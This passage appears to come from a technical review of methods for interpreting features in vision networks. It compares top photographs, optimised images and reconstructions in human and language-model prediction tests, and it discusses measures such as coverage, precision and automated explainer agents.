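The main experiment tested whether reconstructions help a viewer predict a feature's response to new photographs. The viewer was a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, and no people took part. The photographs came from four collections, NABirds and CUB-200 (both birds), Cars, and ImageNet. The researchers trained SAEs on patch vectors from two networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, the second of which matches images with text. Pairing each collection with each network gave eight settings.

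In each setting they drew 1,000 features at random, excluding features that were never active, were active too often, or had more than a fifth of their activation in the background. For each feature they built five pairs of test photographs. The two photographs in a pair had very similar activation vectors, but the feature was at least six times as active in one as in the other. The model saw an explanation of the feature and guessed which photograph had the higher activation. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses. "Text" is a one-sentence description that the same model wrote after seeing the top images.

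| Collection | Network | Text | Top images | Top + reconstructions | Top + low-scoring | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds | DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds | SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB-200 | DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB-200 | SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars | DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
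| Cars | SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet | DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet | SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding low-scoring images to the top images raised accuracy by 5.0 points on average, and adding reconstructions to both raised it by another 1.0. The low-scoring images should be added before reconstructions because they take no extra work to find: the ranking used to find the top images also identifies them.

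The lowest-scoring photographs helped most with the bird collection and least with ImageNet. In a collection of birds, the lowest-scoring photograph is still a bird, so comparing it with high-scoring ones can help identify the markings that differ. In ImageNet, the lowest-scoring photograph for a feather feature could be a teapot, which rules out very little about what the feature responds to.

The gain from reconstructions is small but fairly consistent, with an improvement in seven of the eight settings. Each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.6 or 0.7 points if the 5,000 pairs count as independent, so no single gain of 1 or 2 points is strong evidence on its own. The drop from 76.9% to 76.2% on ImageNet with DINOv3 could also be chance. But reconstructions also lowered accuracy there from 74.7% to 71.4% when the model otherwise had only the top images, and that drop is unlikely to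 be chance. The researchers point out that ImageNet's subjects differ so much that the task is already easier. This could explain why reconstructions add little, but not why they lower accuracy.

The choice of features affects accuracy more than the reconstructions do. In two smaller runs on NABirds with DINOv3, each with 200 features, top images alone gave accuracies of 70.6% and 63.4%. Accuracies from different sets of features therefore shouldn't be compared, and a researcher who tries the method on a handful of features could easily misjudge its value.

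In the second of these runs, the researchers also had the model turn each set of images into a sentence and then make its choices from the sentence alone. When the sentences were based on top and low-scoring images, accuracy was 67.3%. Adding reconstructions left accuracy almost unchanged at 67.1%, although they had raised it from 69.4% to 72.9% when the model saw the images directly. The researchers suggest that one short sentence can't hold all the detail. The model may also have been matching the test photographs to the reconstructions by appearance, without working out a property it could name.

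## How well viewers predict responses from the images

Like the language model in the RecSAEI experiment, people may match new photographs to the explanatory images by appearance alone. How well they seem to understand a direction therefore depends on the test images as well as the explanation.

### Why looking meaningful is not enough

As the BERT study showed, viewers often see a theme that tells them little about the direction. In a prediction test, viewers use the theme they think they have found to choose which of two new images scores higher on the direction. Their choice is correct if the network's activations give that image the higher score.

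Viewers' confidence is a poor substitute for testing their predictions. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe SAE features from six vision transformers and to point to them in new photographs. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, which they were worst at locating.

Researchers also need to compare viewers' accuracy with that of people who see no explanatory images, because some tests are easy to guess. If 60% of people choose correctly without the images in a two-choice test and 67% do with them, the images have raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, even though 67% is 17 points above chance.

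### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict the responses of channels in InceptionV1. They scored each image by the channel's average activation over positions, before ReLU. Each trial showed two new photographs, one from the very top of the channel's ranking of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and one from the very bottom. Beside them were nine high-scoring and nine low-scoring reference images, which were either photographs or images optimised with the recipe from *Feature Visualization*. The participant chose which new photograph matched the high-scoring references, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then saw the answer.

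Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took the test for 45 channels. A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without such knowledge, and also varied the number of reference images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with a margin of two standard errors.

| Reference images | Optimised | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low, first experiment | 82 ± 4 | 92 ± 2 |
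| Nine high and nine low, second experiment | 72 ± 4 | 91 ± 3 |
| One high, second experiment | 64 ± 5 | 73 ± 4 |

Without reference images, participants did little better than chance. Optimised images therefore helped a lot, but photographs helped more. In the first experiment, participants also reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner with photographs, and were very confident in those answers much more often.

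Experts and non-experts did not differ significantly, and both groups did better with photographs than with optimised images. It also made little difference whether the researchers had picked channels that looked easy to interpret or drawn them at random. At least for InceptionV1, this removes the common worry that published optimised images seem more informative than usual because researchers chose easy channels.

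Accuracy with optimised images is less stable than its margin of error suggests. With the same layout of 18 reference images, it was 10 points lower in the second experiment than in the first, while accuracy with photographs hardly changed. The participants and many of the channels were different, and the margin of error doesn't fully account for that.

Photographs weren't better for every channel. For one channel, nine of ten participants were right with optimised images and four with photographs. The figures were reversed for another channel. These were the hardest of the 45 channels, and each figure rests on ten answers, so chance may have exaggerated the contrast. If the top photographs have no obvious theme, it is still worth optimising an image.

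The optimised images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation when the activations matched, but the resulting images had weak colours and hardly resembled anything. Saving an image when its score equals that of the top photographs is therefore less useful, because there may be little to see in it.

### Choosing between two covered patches

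Supporters of optimised images could reply that this test doesn't measure the images' main advantage. An optimised image is supposed to isolate what causes the response, but participants could choose correctly without knowing the cause.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could judge which parts of an image cause a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a plain-coloured square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of it. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought would activate the channel more.

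Five groups of 50 people recruited online each saw a different kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also took the test under all five conditions.

| Reference images | Online participants (% correct) | Two researchers (% correct) | Seconds per answer, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine optimised images | 67 ± 4 | 69 ± 5 | 7.1 |
| Nine photographs | 67 ± 3 | 73 ± 3 | 6.1 |
| Five photographs and four optimised images | 67 ± 3 | 68 ± 4 | 7.8 |
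| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66 ± 3 | 70 ± 4 | 9.0 |
| None | 60 ± 3 | 62 ± 3 | 3.9 |

Every kind of reference image raised viewers' accuracy by only 6 or 7 percentage points. Some simple rules that used no information about the channel did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible was correct 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied part of the photograph.

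Optimised images and photographs had equal averages, but given the margins of error for the two groups, either could be about 5 points better. A gap as large as the 10 to 19 points in the two-photograph test with 18 references is unlikely.

Participants who saw optimised images also agreed with one another less than those who saw no references. Agreement was 0.14 with optimised images, 0.28 with no references and 0.33 with photographs, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people draw more consistent information from photographs because photographs are familiar. The lower agreement may also mean that the optimised images gave different people different ideas of what the channel responded to.

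### Why photographs lose their advantage

When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the two-photograph test online with some of the original channels, photographs again helped more, so the move from a laboratory to online participants doesn't explain the change. It more likely comes from differences in what the two tests require participants to do.

Suppose a channel responds to a dog's muzzle, and its top photographs all show whole dogs. In the two-photograph test, the highest-scoring new photograph probably shows another dog, while the lowest might show a plate of food. A viewer who thinks the channel detects dogs, ears or fur will still answer correctly. Photographs are ideal references for this test because the high-scoring new photograph resembles them in nearly every way, including in the parts that have no effect on the channel.

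The covered-patch test uses two copies of the same photograph of a dog, one with the muzzle covered and the other with the ears covered. A viewer who thinks the direction responds to dogs has to guess, and one who thinks it responds to ears will be wrong. The reference photographs show muzzles and ears together, so neither viewer can use them to correct their interpretation.

This explains why photographs lose their advantage, but not why optimised images don't gain one, since an optimised image could show the muzzle without the ears. Perhaps viewers don't recognise an optimised muzzle as the same feature they see in a photograph. The optimised image may also contain patterns that matter little in photographs, because the network can process the two kinds of image differently in earlier layers.

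The test may also be too coarse to reveal a modest advantage from optimised images. The covered square takes up 16% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, enough to hide a muzzle and much of the face around it. The effect of moving the square varied widely, and participants tended to do better when the effect was large. Optimised images would be more likely to help in a test with smaller patches, chosen to distinguish between two specific explanations.

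### Larger and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph test on nine networks to test whether larger networks are easier to interpret. They might be, because in a network with more neurons, each one is less likely to have to represent several things. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million adjustable weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled photographs and others on 400 million images with captions.

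The researchers picked 84 channels or neurons at random from each network and collected 30 answers for each unit under every condition. With photographs as references, viewers' accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were somewhat harder. Networks that were trained on more images or classified more accurately were no easier to interpret, and with optimised references the more accurate classifiers seemed harder to interpret.

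Photographs were more helpful than optimised images for all seven convolutional networks. Weak optimisation is unlikely to be the reason, because Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the settings for each channel until the optimised images scored at least as high as any photograph. Optimised images were clearly more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, but still less helpful than photographs. For the two vision transformers, the researchers tested only photographs because they had no optimisation method they trusted.

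These results concern single channels and neurons in networks available in 2023. They don't show whether SAE features in newer networks are easier to understand, or whether newer optimisation methods would close the gap.

### When the photographs are less extreme

The accuracy of 80% applies to test photographs from the extreme ends of the ranking. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP, Zimmermann and colleagues also used less extreme test photographs with the same references. In the mildest version, with test photographs from around the 99th percentile of the activations, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and was close to chance with optimised images. With photographs as references, accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

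ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so roughly 12,800 of them would score above the 99th percentile. A researcher who has studied nine top images may be unable to predict the channel's response to most of those 12,800.

One objection is that the test is unfair if a channel responds to dogs at its highest scores and to cars at lower ones, because viewers who have seen only dogs can't be expected to recognise a car. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, which suggests that the stronger and weaker responses were of the same kind.

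A single peak is weak evidence that the responses come from only one kind of content. In the invented feature used to explain retrieval, 300 dogs score around 3 and 200 cars around 1.5, yet the sum of their two bell curves has only one peak, near 1.6, and falls steadily after it. If the responses here also mixed two kinds of content, the drop in accuracy would partly reflect missing examples instead of a failure to understand the ones shown. Either way, the top images were not enough to predict ordinary responses.

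People's accuracy on the easy version for a given channel was also a poor predictor of how much their accuracy dropped on the harder versions, so a good score on extreme photographs doesn't identify the channels that people understand over their whole range.

### Replacing viewers with a measure of similarity

Human experiments are too expensive to cover a whole network. Researchers estimate that testing the roughly 7,000 channels of InceptionV1 would cost about 25,000 dollars. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people.

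For each test photograph q, the method computes

D(q) = average similarity to the high-scoring references − average similarity to the low-scoring references

It then turns the difference between the two test photographs into the probability of a correct answer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^{−α(D(q_high) − D(q_low))})

Here q_high is the photograph that the channel scores higher, and α sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probability. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

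For example, if q_high has average similarities of 0.60 and 0.35 to the two sets of references, D(q_high) is 0.25. If q_low has similarities of 0.40 and 0.45, D(q_low) is −0.05, and the difference is 0.30. The paper gives α as 0.16, but this can't be right if the similarities are plain cosines. The difference would then be at most 4 and p at most 0.65, yet some channels score 0.99. Dividing by 0.16 instead of multiplying gives a believable p of 0.87 for the example, so the researchers probably did that.

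The scores closely match the earlier human results. Their correlation with human accuracy was 0.98 across the tested networks and 0.80 across individual channels and neurons. Each human score came from only about 30 answers, so even a perfect measure would be expected to reach only about 0.82 across channels and neurons.

Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to predict how well people would do on untested channels. They picked the 42 untested channels with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, and tested 236 participants on them. As predicted, people did best on the highest-scoring channels and worst on the lowest-scoring ones, with randomly chosen channels in between.

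DreamSim predicts which channels people will find easy by comparing only how the images look, without access to the channel's activations. People may reason differently, but they don't need to know what causes the activations to do well. A high score on the human test is therefore good evidence that a channel's extreme images look alike, but much weaker evidence that a viewer knows why they activate it.

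The score is useful for comparisons that would be impossible with people. Across more than 70 million channels and neurons in 835 networks, it tended to be lower for networks that classify images more accurately. It also tended to fall as networks improved during training.

Other automatic methods measure different things. *AutoPsych* replaces people with similarity models in an odd-one-out task for neurons and SAE features. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) rates, among other things, how clearly a set of example images shares a common theme. This is closer to measuring whether the images look meaningful than whether someone can use them to predict a response.

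### Finding the answer by elimination

In the two-photograph test, a viewer can also find the right answer by rejecting the wrong one. If the low-scoring references all show corn and one of the new photographs shows corn, the viewer can infer that the other is correct without knowing what the channel responds to. Some participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues said they used this strategy.

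Colin and colleagues tested how well people predict a channel's responses when the reference images reveal almost nothing about what activates it. They replaced the high-scoring references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around place 25,000 out of 50,000. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

In the original experiment, accuracy was 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured from the new baselines, ViT-B/32 has the larger gain, at about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50. But uncertainty in the baselines alone could shift this difference by about 3 points, so it is safer to conclude that the test doesn't show which of the two networks is easier to interpret.

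Participants also predicted responses better from photographs than from optimised images when they saw only high-scoring references, so the advantage of photographs can't come entirely from using low-scoring references to rule out an answer.

### Pointing to sparse autoencoder features

To keep participants from answering by elimination, Colin and colleagues developed a test with no wrong photograph to rule out. They trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer of six vision transformers and selected the features that mattered most for classifying a varied set of ImageNet photographs. For each feature, participants saw one image made with MACO, the nine photographs that activated the feature most, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active. They then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph.

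The score compares the click with a heatmap of the new photograph. If p is the share of pixels with values at or below the clicked one, and p_μ is the corresponding share for the heatmap's average value, the score is

0.5 × p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

Suppose the average value is higher than the values of 70% of the pixels, as it might be for a feature active in one small region. A click on a pixel at the 94th percentile then scores 0.9, and one at the 35th percentile scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5 whether the feature is concentrated in one place or spread out.

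In a separate task, people described the features in their own words. The table gives the typical click score for each network as a percentage, how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were, and how confident people were on a scale from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 377 participants across the two tasks.

| Network | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
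|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The two supervised networks learned from labelled images, and the other four learned from unlabelled images or from captions. All four had lower click scores and less agreement than ViT-B, the supervised network of similar size. Performance on other tasks didn't account for the differences. Networks whose features were active in small regions tended to do better, but this pattern is tentative because it comes from only six networks.

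The feature selection may favour the supervised networks. Features that matter for ImageNet's labels are close to what a network trained to predict labels has learned, but they may be less representative of what DINOv2 or SigLIP has learned. The scores also aren't measured against what a person would achieve without an explanation. Someone who just clicked on the main object might well score above 50, as the object rule did in the covered-patch test.

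### Photographs and synthetic images on current networks

The SAE test can't show whether the photographs or the MACO image helped more, because every participant saw both. The experiments with VITAL, accentuation and RecSAEI described earlier don't settle the question for current networks, and neither do the EnergyDPS ratings that Zhou and colleagues collected.

None of these studies had one group of people predict a current network's responses from photographs and another from synthetic images. The finding that photographs help more therefore comes from seven convolutional networks and the optimisation method in *Feature Visualization*. Newer methods produce more recognisable images, which could make matching easier, but the covered-patch results are a reason to doubt that recognisable images alone would help people identify what causes a response. A fair comparison would test separate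 groups on the same new photographs, including a group that sees no explanatory images. The test photographs would span the whole range of scores and include copies with different parts covered.

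## Testing an interpretation before relying on it

A row of dog faces at the top of a ranking suggests that dog faces raise the score. Before relying on this interpretation, a researcher has to look for cases where it fails. The checks below are listed roughly in order of increasing effort.

### Writing the interpretation down

A written interpretation should be precise enough for someone who has never seen the top images to sort new photographs with it. "Dog faces" is too vague because it leaves open whether wolves, cartoon dogs and dogs in profile count. The interpretation should also state which scores it covers. "Photographs with a dog's face score higher than photographs without one" is a claim about the whole collection, while "the hundred highest-scoring photographs show dogs' faces" is much weaker and could be true of a feature that is active mostly for cars.

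Before looking at any test images, the researcher also decides how to combine the values at different positions into one score and what score counts as active. The test images must be new, because a description based on nine photographs will fit those nine. If the description fails a test and the researcher rewrites it, the new version also needs new images.

### Coverage and precision

Suppose 500 photographs in a collection of 50,000 activate a feature, 1,000 show a dog's face, and 400 do both. Two shares describe how well "dog faces" fits:

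coverage = 400 / 500 = 80% of the activating photographs show a dog's face

precision = 400 / 1,000 = 40% of the dog-face photographs activate the feature

Someone who looks only at activating photographs sees that 80% show dog faces and would probably be satisfied, although most dog faces don't activate the feature. The description has some value, since only 0.2% of the other photographs activate the feature, but it is too broad. Examining the 600 inactive dog faces may reveal the missing condition. If most of them show dogs in profile, "dog faces seen from the front" might fit 450 photographs, of which 360 activate the feature. Precision would then rise to 80% and coverage fall to 72%. The 100 activating photographs without a dog's face also need checking. If they all show cars, the feature has a second facet that the description leaves out.

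Plain accuracy does not show any of this. Predicting that the feature activates on every dog-face photograph and no others is correct for 98.6% of the collection, but predicting that it never activates is correct for 99%. Intersection over union is a better measure because it ignores photographs that neither activate the feature nor show the concept. It is 0.36 for "dog faces" and 0.61 for the narrower version.

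Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such measures by corrupting correct labels. They either deleted half of a concept's labels at random, as if the description were too narrow, or added as many false labels as there were true ones, as if it were too broad. A sound measure should fall in both cases. Coverage, which they call recall, never fell when they added labels. Many studies measure only coverage, because they show people a neuron's top images and ask whether a description fits them. Precision often failed to fall when they deleted labels. Only five measures passed both tests, including intersection over union and the ordinary correlation between labels and activations. Correlation was also best at ranking correct descriptions above wrong ones for neurons whose function was already known.

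### Predicting scores across the whole range

The next step is to give someone the description and ask them to predict scores for new photographs. The photographs should cover the full range of scores, including some that leave the feature inactive.

Choosing test photographs requires care because most concepts are rare. In the invented collection, 100 random photographs would contain about one that activates the feature and two that show a dog's face. A common shortcut is to mix top images with random ones, for example 25 of each. But the 25 random photographs would include only 0.3 of the inactive dog faces on average, so the test would usually not reveal the description's main fault. Correlation computed on such a mixture failed the test with added labels. It is better to sample from both lists, the photographs that activate the feature and those that show a dog's face.

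In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) use this idea to make an estimate for the whole collection. They more often select photographs whose labels are likely to matter, judging by both the activation and an automatic guess about the concept. They then weight each answer to correct for this selection, so a photograph with 20 times the usual chance of being selected counts for a twentieth as much. This method needs about one-thirtieth as many labels as random sampling.

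Labelling errors are a serious problem for rare concepts. The online raters gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If ten photographs in 1,000 show a concept, one rater would correctly mark about nine of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. The researchers therefore use Bayes' rule to combine the raters' answers with a prior probability that the concept is present. If the prior is 1% and two raters both answer yes, the resulting probability is only 31%. Testing one description with 90 photographs and two raters per photograph costs $0.72, compared with about $600 for labelling all 50,000 photographs three times.

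They used the method on descriptions of 100 neurons in each of two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The best of five description methods reached an average correlation of only 0.19. Some of the same researchers developed that method, but it may have done best because it was the only one that fits descriptions to the whole range of activations. Rating errors and the limit of one concept per description partly explain the low correlations. Even so, a sensible-sounding label for a neuron may predict little about its activations.

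The pattern of errors helps show why an interpretation fails. If predictions are good for the highest-scoring images but poor in the middle of the range, the description probably covers only one of several facets, or the weaker responses come from interference. If predictions are poor even for the highest-scoring images, the theme probably appeared by chance in the few images that suggested it.

### Repeating the test with random directions

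Suppose a viewer studies a direction's top images, writes a description and then picks the higher-scoring photograph in 78 of 100 new pairs. The same viewer goes through the same steps for a random direction in that layer, without knowing which is which, and gets 64 of 100. The gain over the random direction is 14 points, and its standard error is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 100 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 100) ≈ 0.063

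or about 6 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 26 points, so the direction probably has some advantage, but it could be slight. Using 400 pairs for each direction would halve the standard error.

Random directions also differ from one another, and testing more pairs would not remove that source of uncertainty. It is safer to test twenty random directions than one. If three of the twenty reach 78%, the direction under study is not unusual, even if a comparison with a single random direction suggested it was. Because this comparison gives an answer for the layer and image collection in use, there is no need to settle the general dispute about whether random directions are as meaningful as neurons.

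A description that fails this check may still be true. Dog faces may raise the score along this direction, but they may also raise it along many others, in which case the researcher learns little about this one. If the cause is a dominant principal component, the researcher should remove it and repeat the comparison.

### Separating properties that occur together

If the top photographs show dogs in snow, the researcher needs dogs without snow and snow without dogs. The table gives invented average scores for four possible explanations:

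| The direction responds to | Dog in snow | Dog, no snow | Snow, no dog | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Each of them, adding up | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only the two together | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last three columns can be used to distinguish the explanations. Photographs that a CAV's classifier wrongly accepts are a convenient source for the third column. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used such photographs to build their deliberately wrong directions.

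Real averages will be less clear, partly because photographs of dogs without snow differ in other ways, such as being taken indoors. Editing a single photograph avoids this problem. The researcher replaces the snow with grass, leaves the dog unchanged and compares the scores before and after the edit. A control edit replaces the snow with different snow. If the score drops as much as it did with grass, the editing itself disturbs the network, and the drop after the grass edit is not evidence that snow matters.

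A similar experiment can show which part of one photograph activates a feature. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) starts with a blank image and puts back patches of the original, most important first, recording how quickly the feature's activation returns. In a CLIP vision transformer, the activation returned much faster when the researchers ordered the patches by their estimated influence on the feature than by the feature's activation at each patch.

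These experiments show what raises the score but not how the network uses the feature. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, argue that researchers should also test their interpretations with controlled experiments inside the network. They change the sparse autoencoder features directly and observe how the network's behaviour changes.

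### Changing the collection, the seed and the method

If a second collection of images suggests a different theme, comparing the top scores from the two collections helps to explain why. If one collection's scores are much lower, it may lack the concept that the direction responds to. If the scores are similar, the direction may respond to several facets, or the themes may be an example of the illusion found in BERT.

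To check an optimised image, the researcher repeats the run from new random noise. If the pictures differ but all score highly, the direction may have several facets. If some runs end at much lower scores, the optimiser probably got stuck. A detail that appears in every run may still come from the method, so the researcher still needs the comparisons with random directions and with a second kind of restriction. Low path similarity is another reason to treat an optimised image as a suggestion to test on photographs.

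SAE features also depend on the seed used to train the SAE. If a feature has no match in an SAE trained with a different seed, its description may still be correct, but the description applies only to the first SAE and is weak evidence about how the network organises its activations.

### Generating images from a description

Some recent systems automate both describing the images and testing the description. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, applied one to neurons in two visual areas of macaque brains, V1 and the later area V4. They tested the generated images on network models of the neurons rather than on monkeys. These models predict each neuron's firing from the activations of a vision network, so each modelled neuron plays much the same role as a direction.

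For every neuron, the system finds the 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest predicted response. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro turns captions of these photographs into a short description, and then into prompts for an image generator. The system then rotates, scales and shifts each generated image to find the version that produces the strongest response.

The best generated image scored above the 95th percentile of natural photographs for 96.1% of the 205 neurons in V4. Random images that went through the same spatial search did so for 8.8%, which is surprisingly low. By definition, one random photograph exceeds the 95th percentile 5% of the time, and the best of ten would do so 40% of the time even without the search. The random images therefore seem to have had fewer chances than the generated ones, which would exaggerate the gap. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked almost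 as well in V4, but in V1 they succeeded for only 56.6% of the neurons tested. Lad and colleagues suggest that language is poorly suited to describing the simple visual properties involved.

Taking the best image also makes the test easier to pass. If generated dog faces activated the invented feature 40% of the time, as the photographs do, 99.4% of sets of ten would include at least one that activates it. The interpretation "dog faces" would therefore pass, even though most dog faces don't activate the feature. Reporting the share of generated images that score highly would reveal this problem. The test also can't check claims about size or orientation, because of the spatial search.

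Coverage is harder to test with generated images. If a feature responds to all dogs and the description is "poodles", every generated poodle will activate it strongly, but the test won't show that other breeds do too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* reports this weakness in *CoSy* (2024), an earlier method that scores descriptions with generated images. Testing coverage still requires looking for photographs that activate the feature but don't fit the description.

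### Language models as viewers and experimenters

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) use a language model to predict the activations of vision SAE features. They cut each image into a grid of 16 squares and have another model caption every square. The language model writes a description of the feature from the captions and activations for five top-activating images. It then predicts the activation of each square in five other top-activating images and five random ones, using only the description and the captions. They measure the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

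The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of network, SAE type and image collection. In one combination it was 0.35 with the right captions and about zero when the researchers shuffled them, so the captions were informative. None of the usual measures of SAE quality, including how similar a feature's top images are, correlated strongly with these results. A feature with a good MonoSemanticity Score may therefore still fail a prediction test.

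Evidence that the method agrees with people is limited. The correlation between its results and those of human participants was 0.62, but this was based on only 14 images and two features, and the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. A low result may also be due to captions that leave out the relevant pattern. Mixing top and random images can hide the fact that a description is too broad. Predicting square by square helps a little, because top images also contain inactive squares.

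A language model can also design the experiments. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent called SAIA that looks for properties that affect a vision model's output. It can retrieve the images the model scores highest, generate new ones and edit existing ones. SAIA proposes a property, generates images of the same object with and without that property, and compares the model's scores. If the scores don't differ enough, it revises the proposal and tests again, usually stopping after two to four rounds and always by the tenth. In one case, it found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms.

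Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with a known dependence, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when the background is not a beach. Its descriptions generally predicted the models' scores better with each round of revision, and they were more accurate than those from MAIA, an earlier agent without this step. When a model needed two properties at once, SAIA found both in 80% of cases. When either property was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one. Each group had only five models, but the weakness matters for polysemantic directions, where dogs alone or cars alone may be enough to produce a high score. A sensible addition would be a second search among high-scoring photographs that lack the property already found.

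The experiments used the scores of complete models. The same loop could use the score along a hidden direction, but this has not yet been shown to work, especially for patterns that an image generator draws badly. Li and colleagues also warn that the language model's biases can limit which explanations it generates.

MAIA's results on hidden neurons are a reason for caution. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, MAIA's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.12 with the activations, while the best method, which runs no experiments, reached 0.19. Describing 100 neurons cost about $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for ViT-B/16, and the first attempt produced no description for roughly 10 and 20 of them, respectively. The test used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a newer one may do better. An agent's description still needs the same checks as a person's, on images the agent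 has not seen.

### Matching images and checks to the question

The choice of images depends on what the researcher wants to know about the direction:

| Question | Suitable images | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| What activates it most? | Top photographs with their scores; optimised images if the photographs share no clear theme | Random directions; a second collection; other seeds and path similarity for optimised images |
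| What does it respond to across its range? | Random photographs from every score band, grouped into facets; photographs that show the proposed concept, whatever their score | Coverage and precision; correlation between predicted and actual scores |
| Why does this photograph activate it? | The photograph with influential regions marked; a masked accentuation; a RecSAEI reconstruction | Cover or restore the marked region; feed a reconstruction back into the network |
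| Which property causes the response? | Photographs that show each property without the other; edited copies that differ in one property; optimised images to suggest candidates | Compare all four combinations; make a control edit of similar size |
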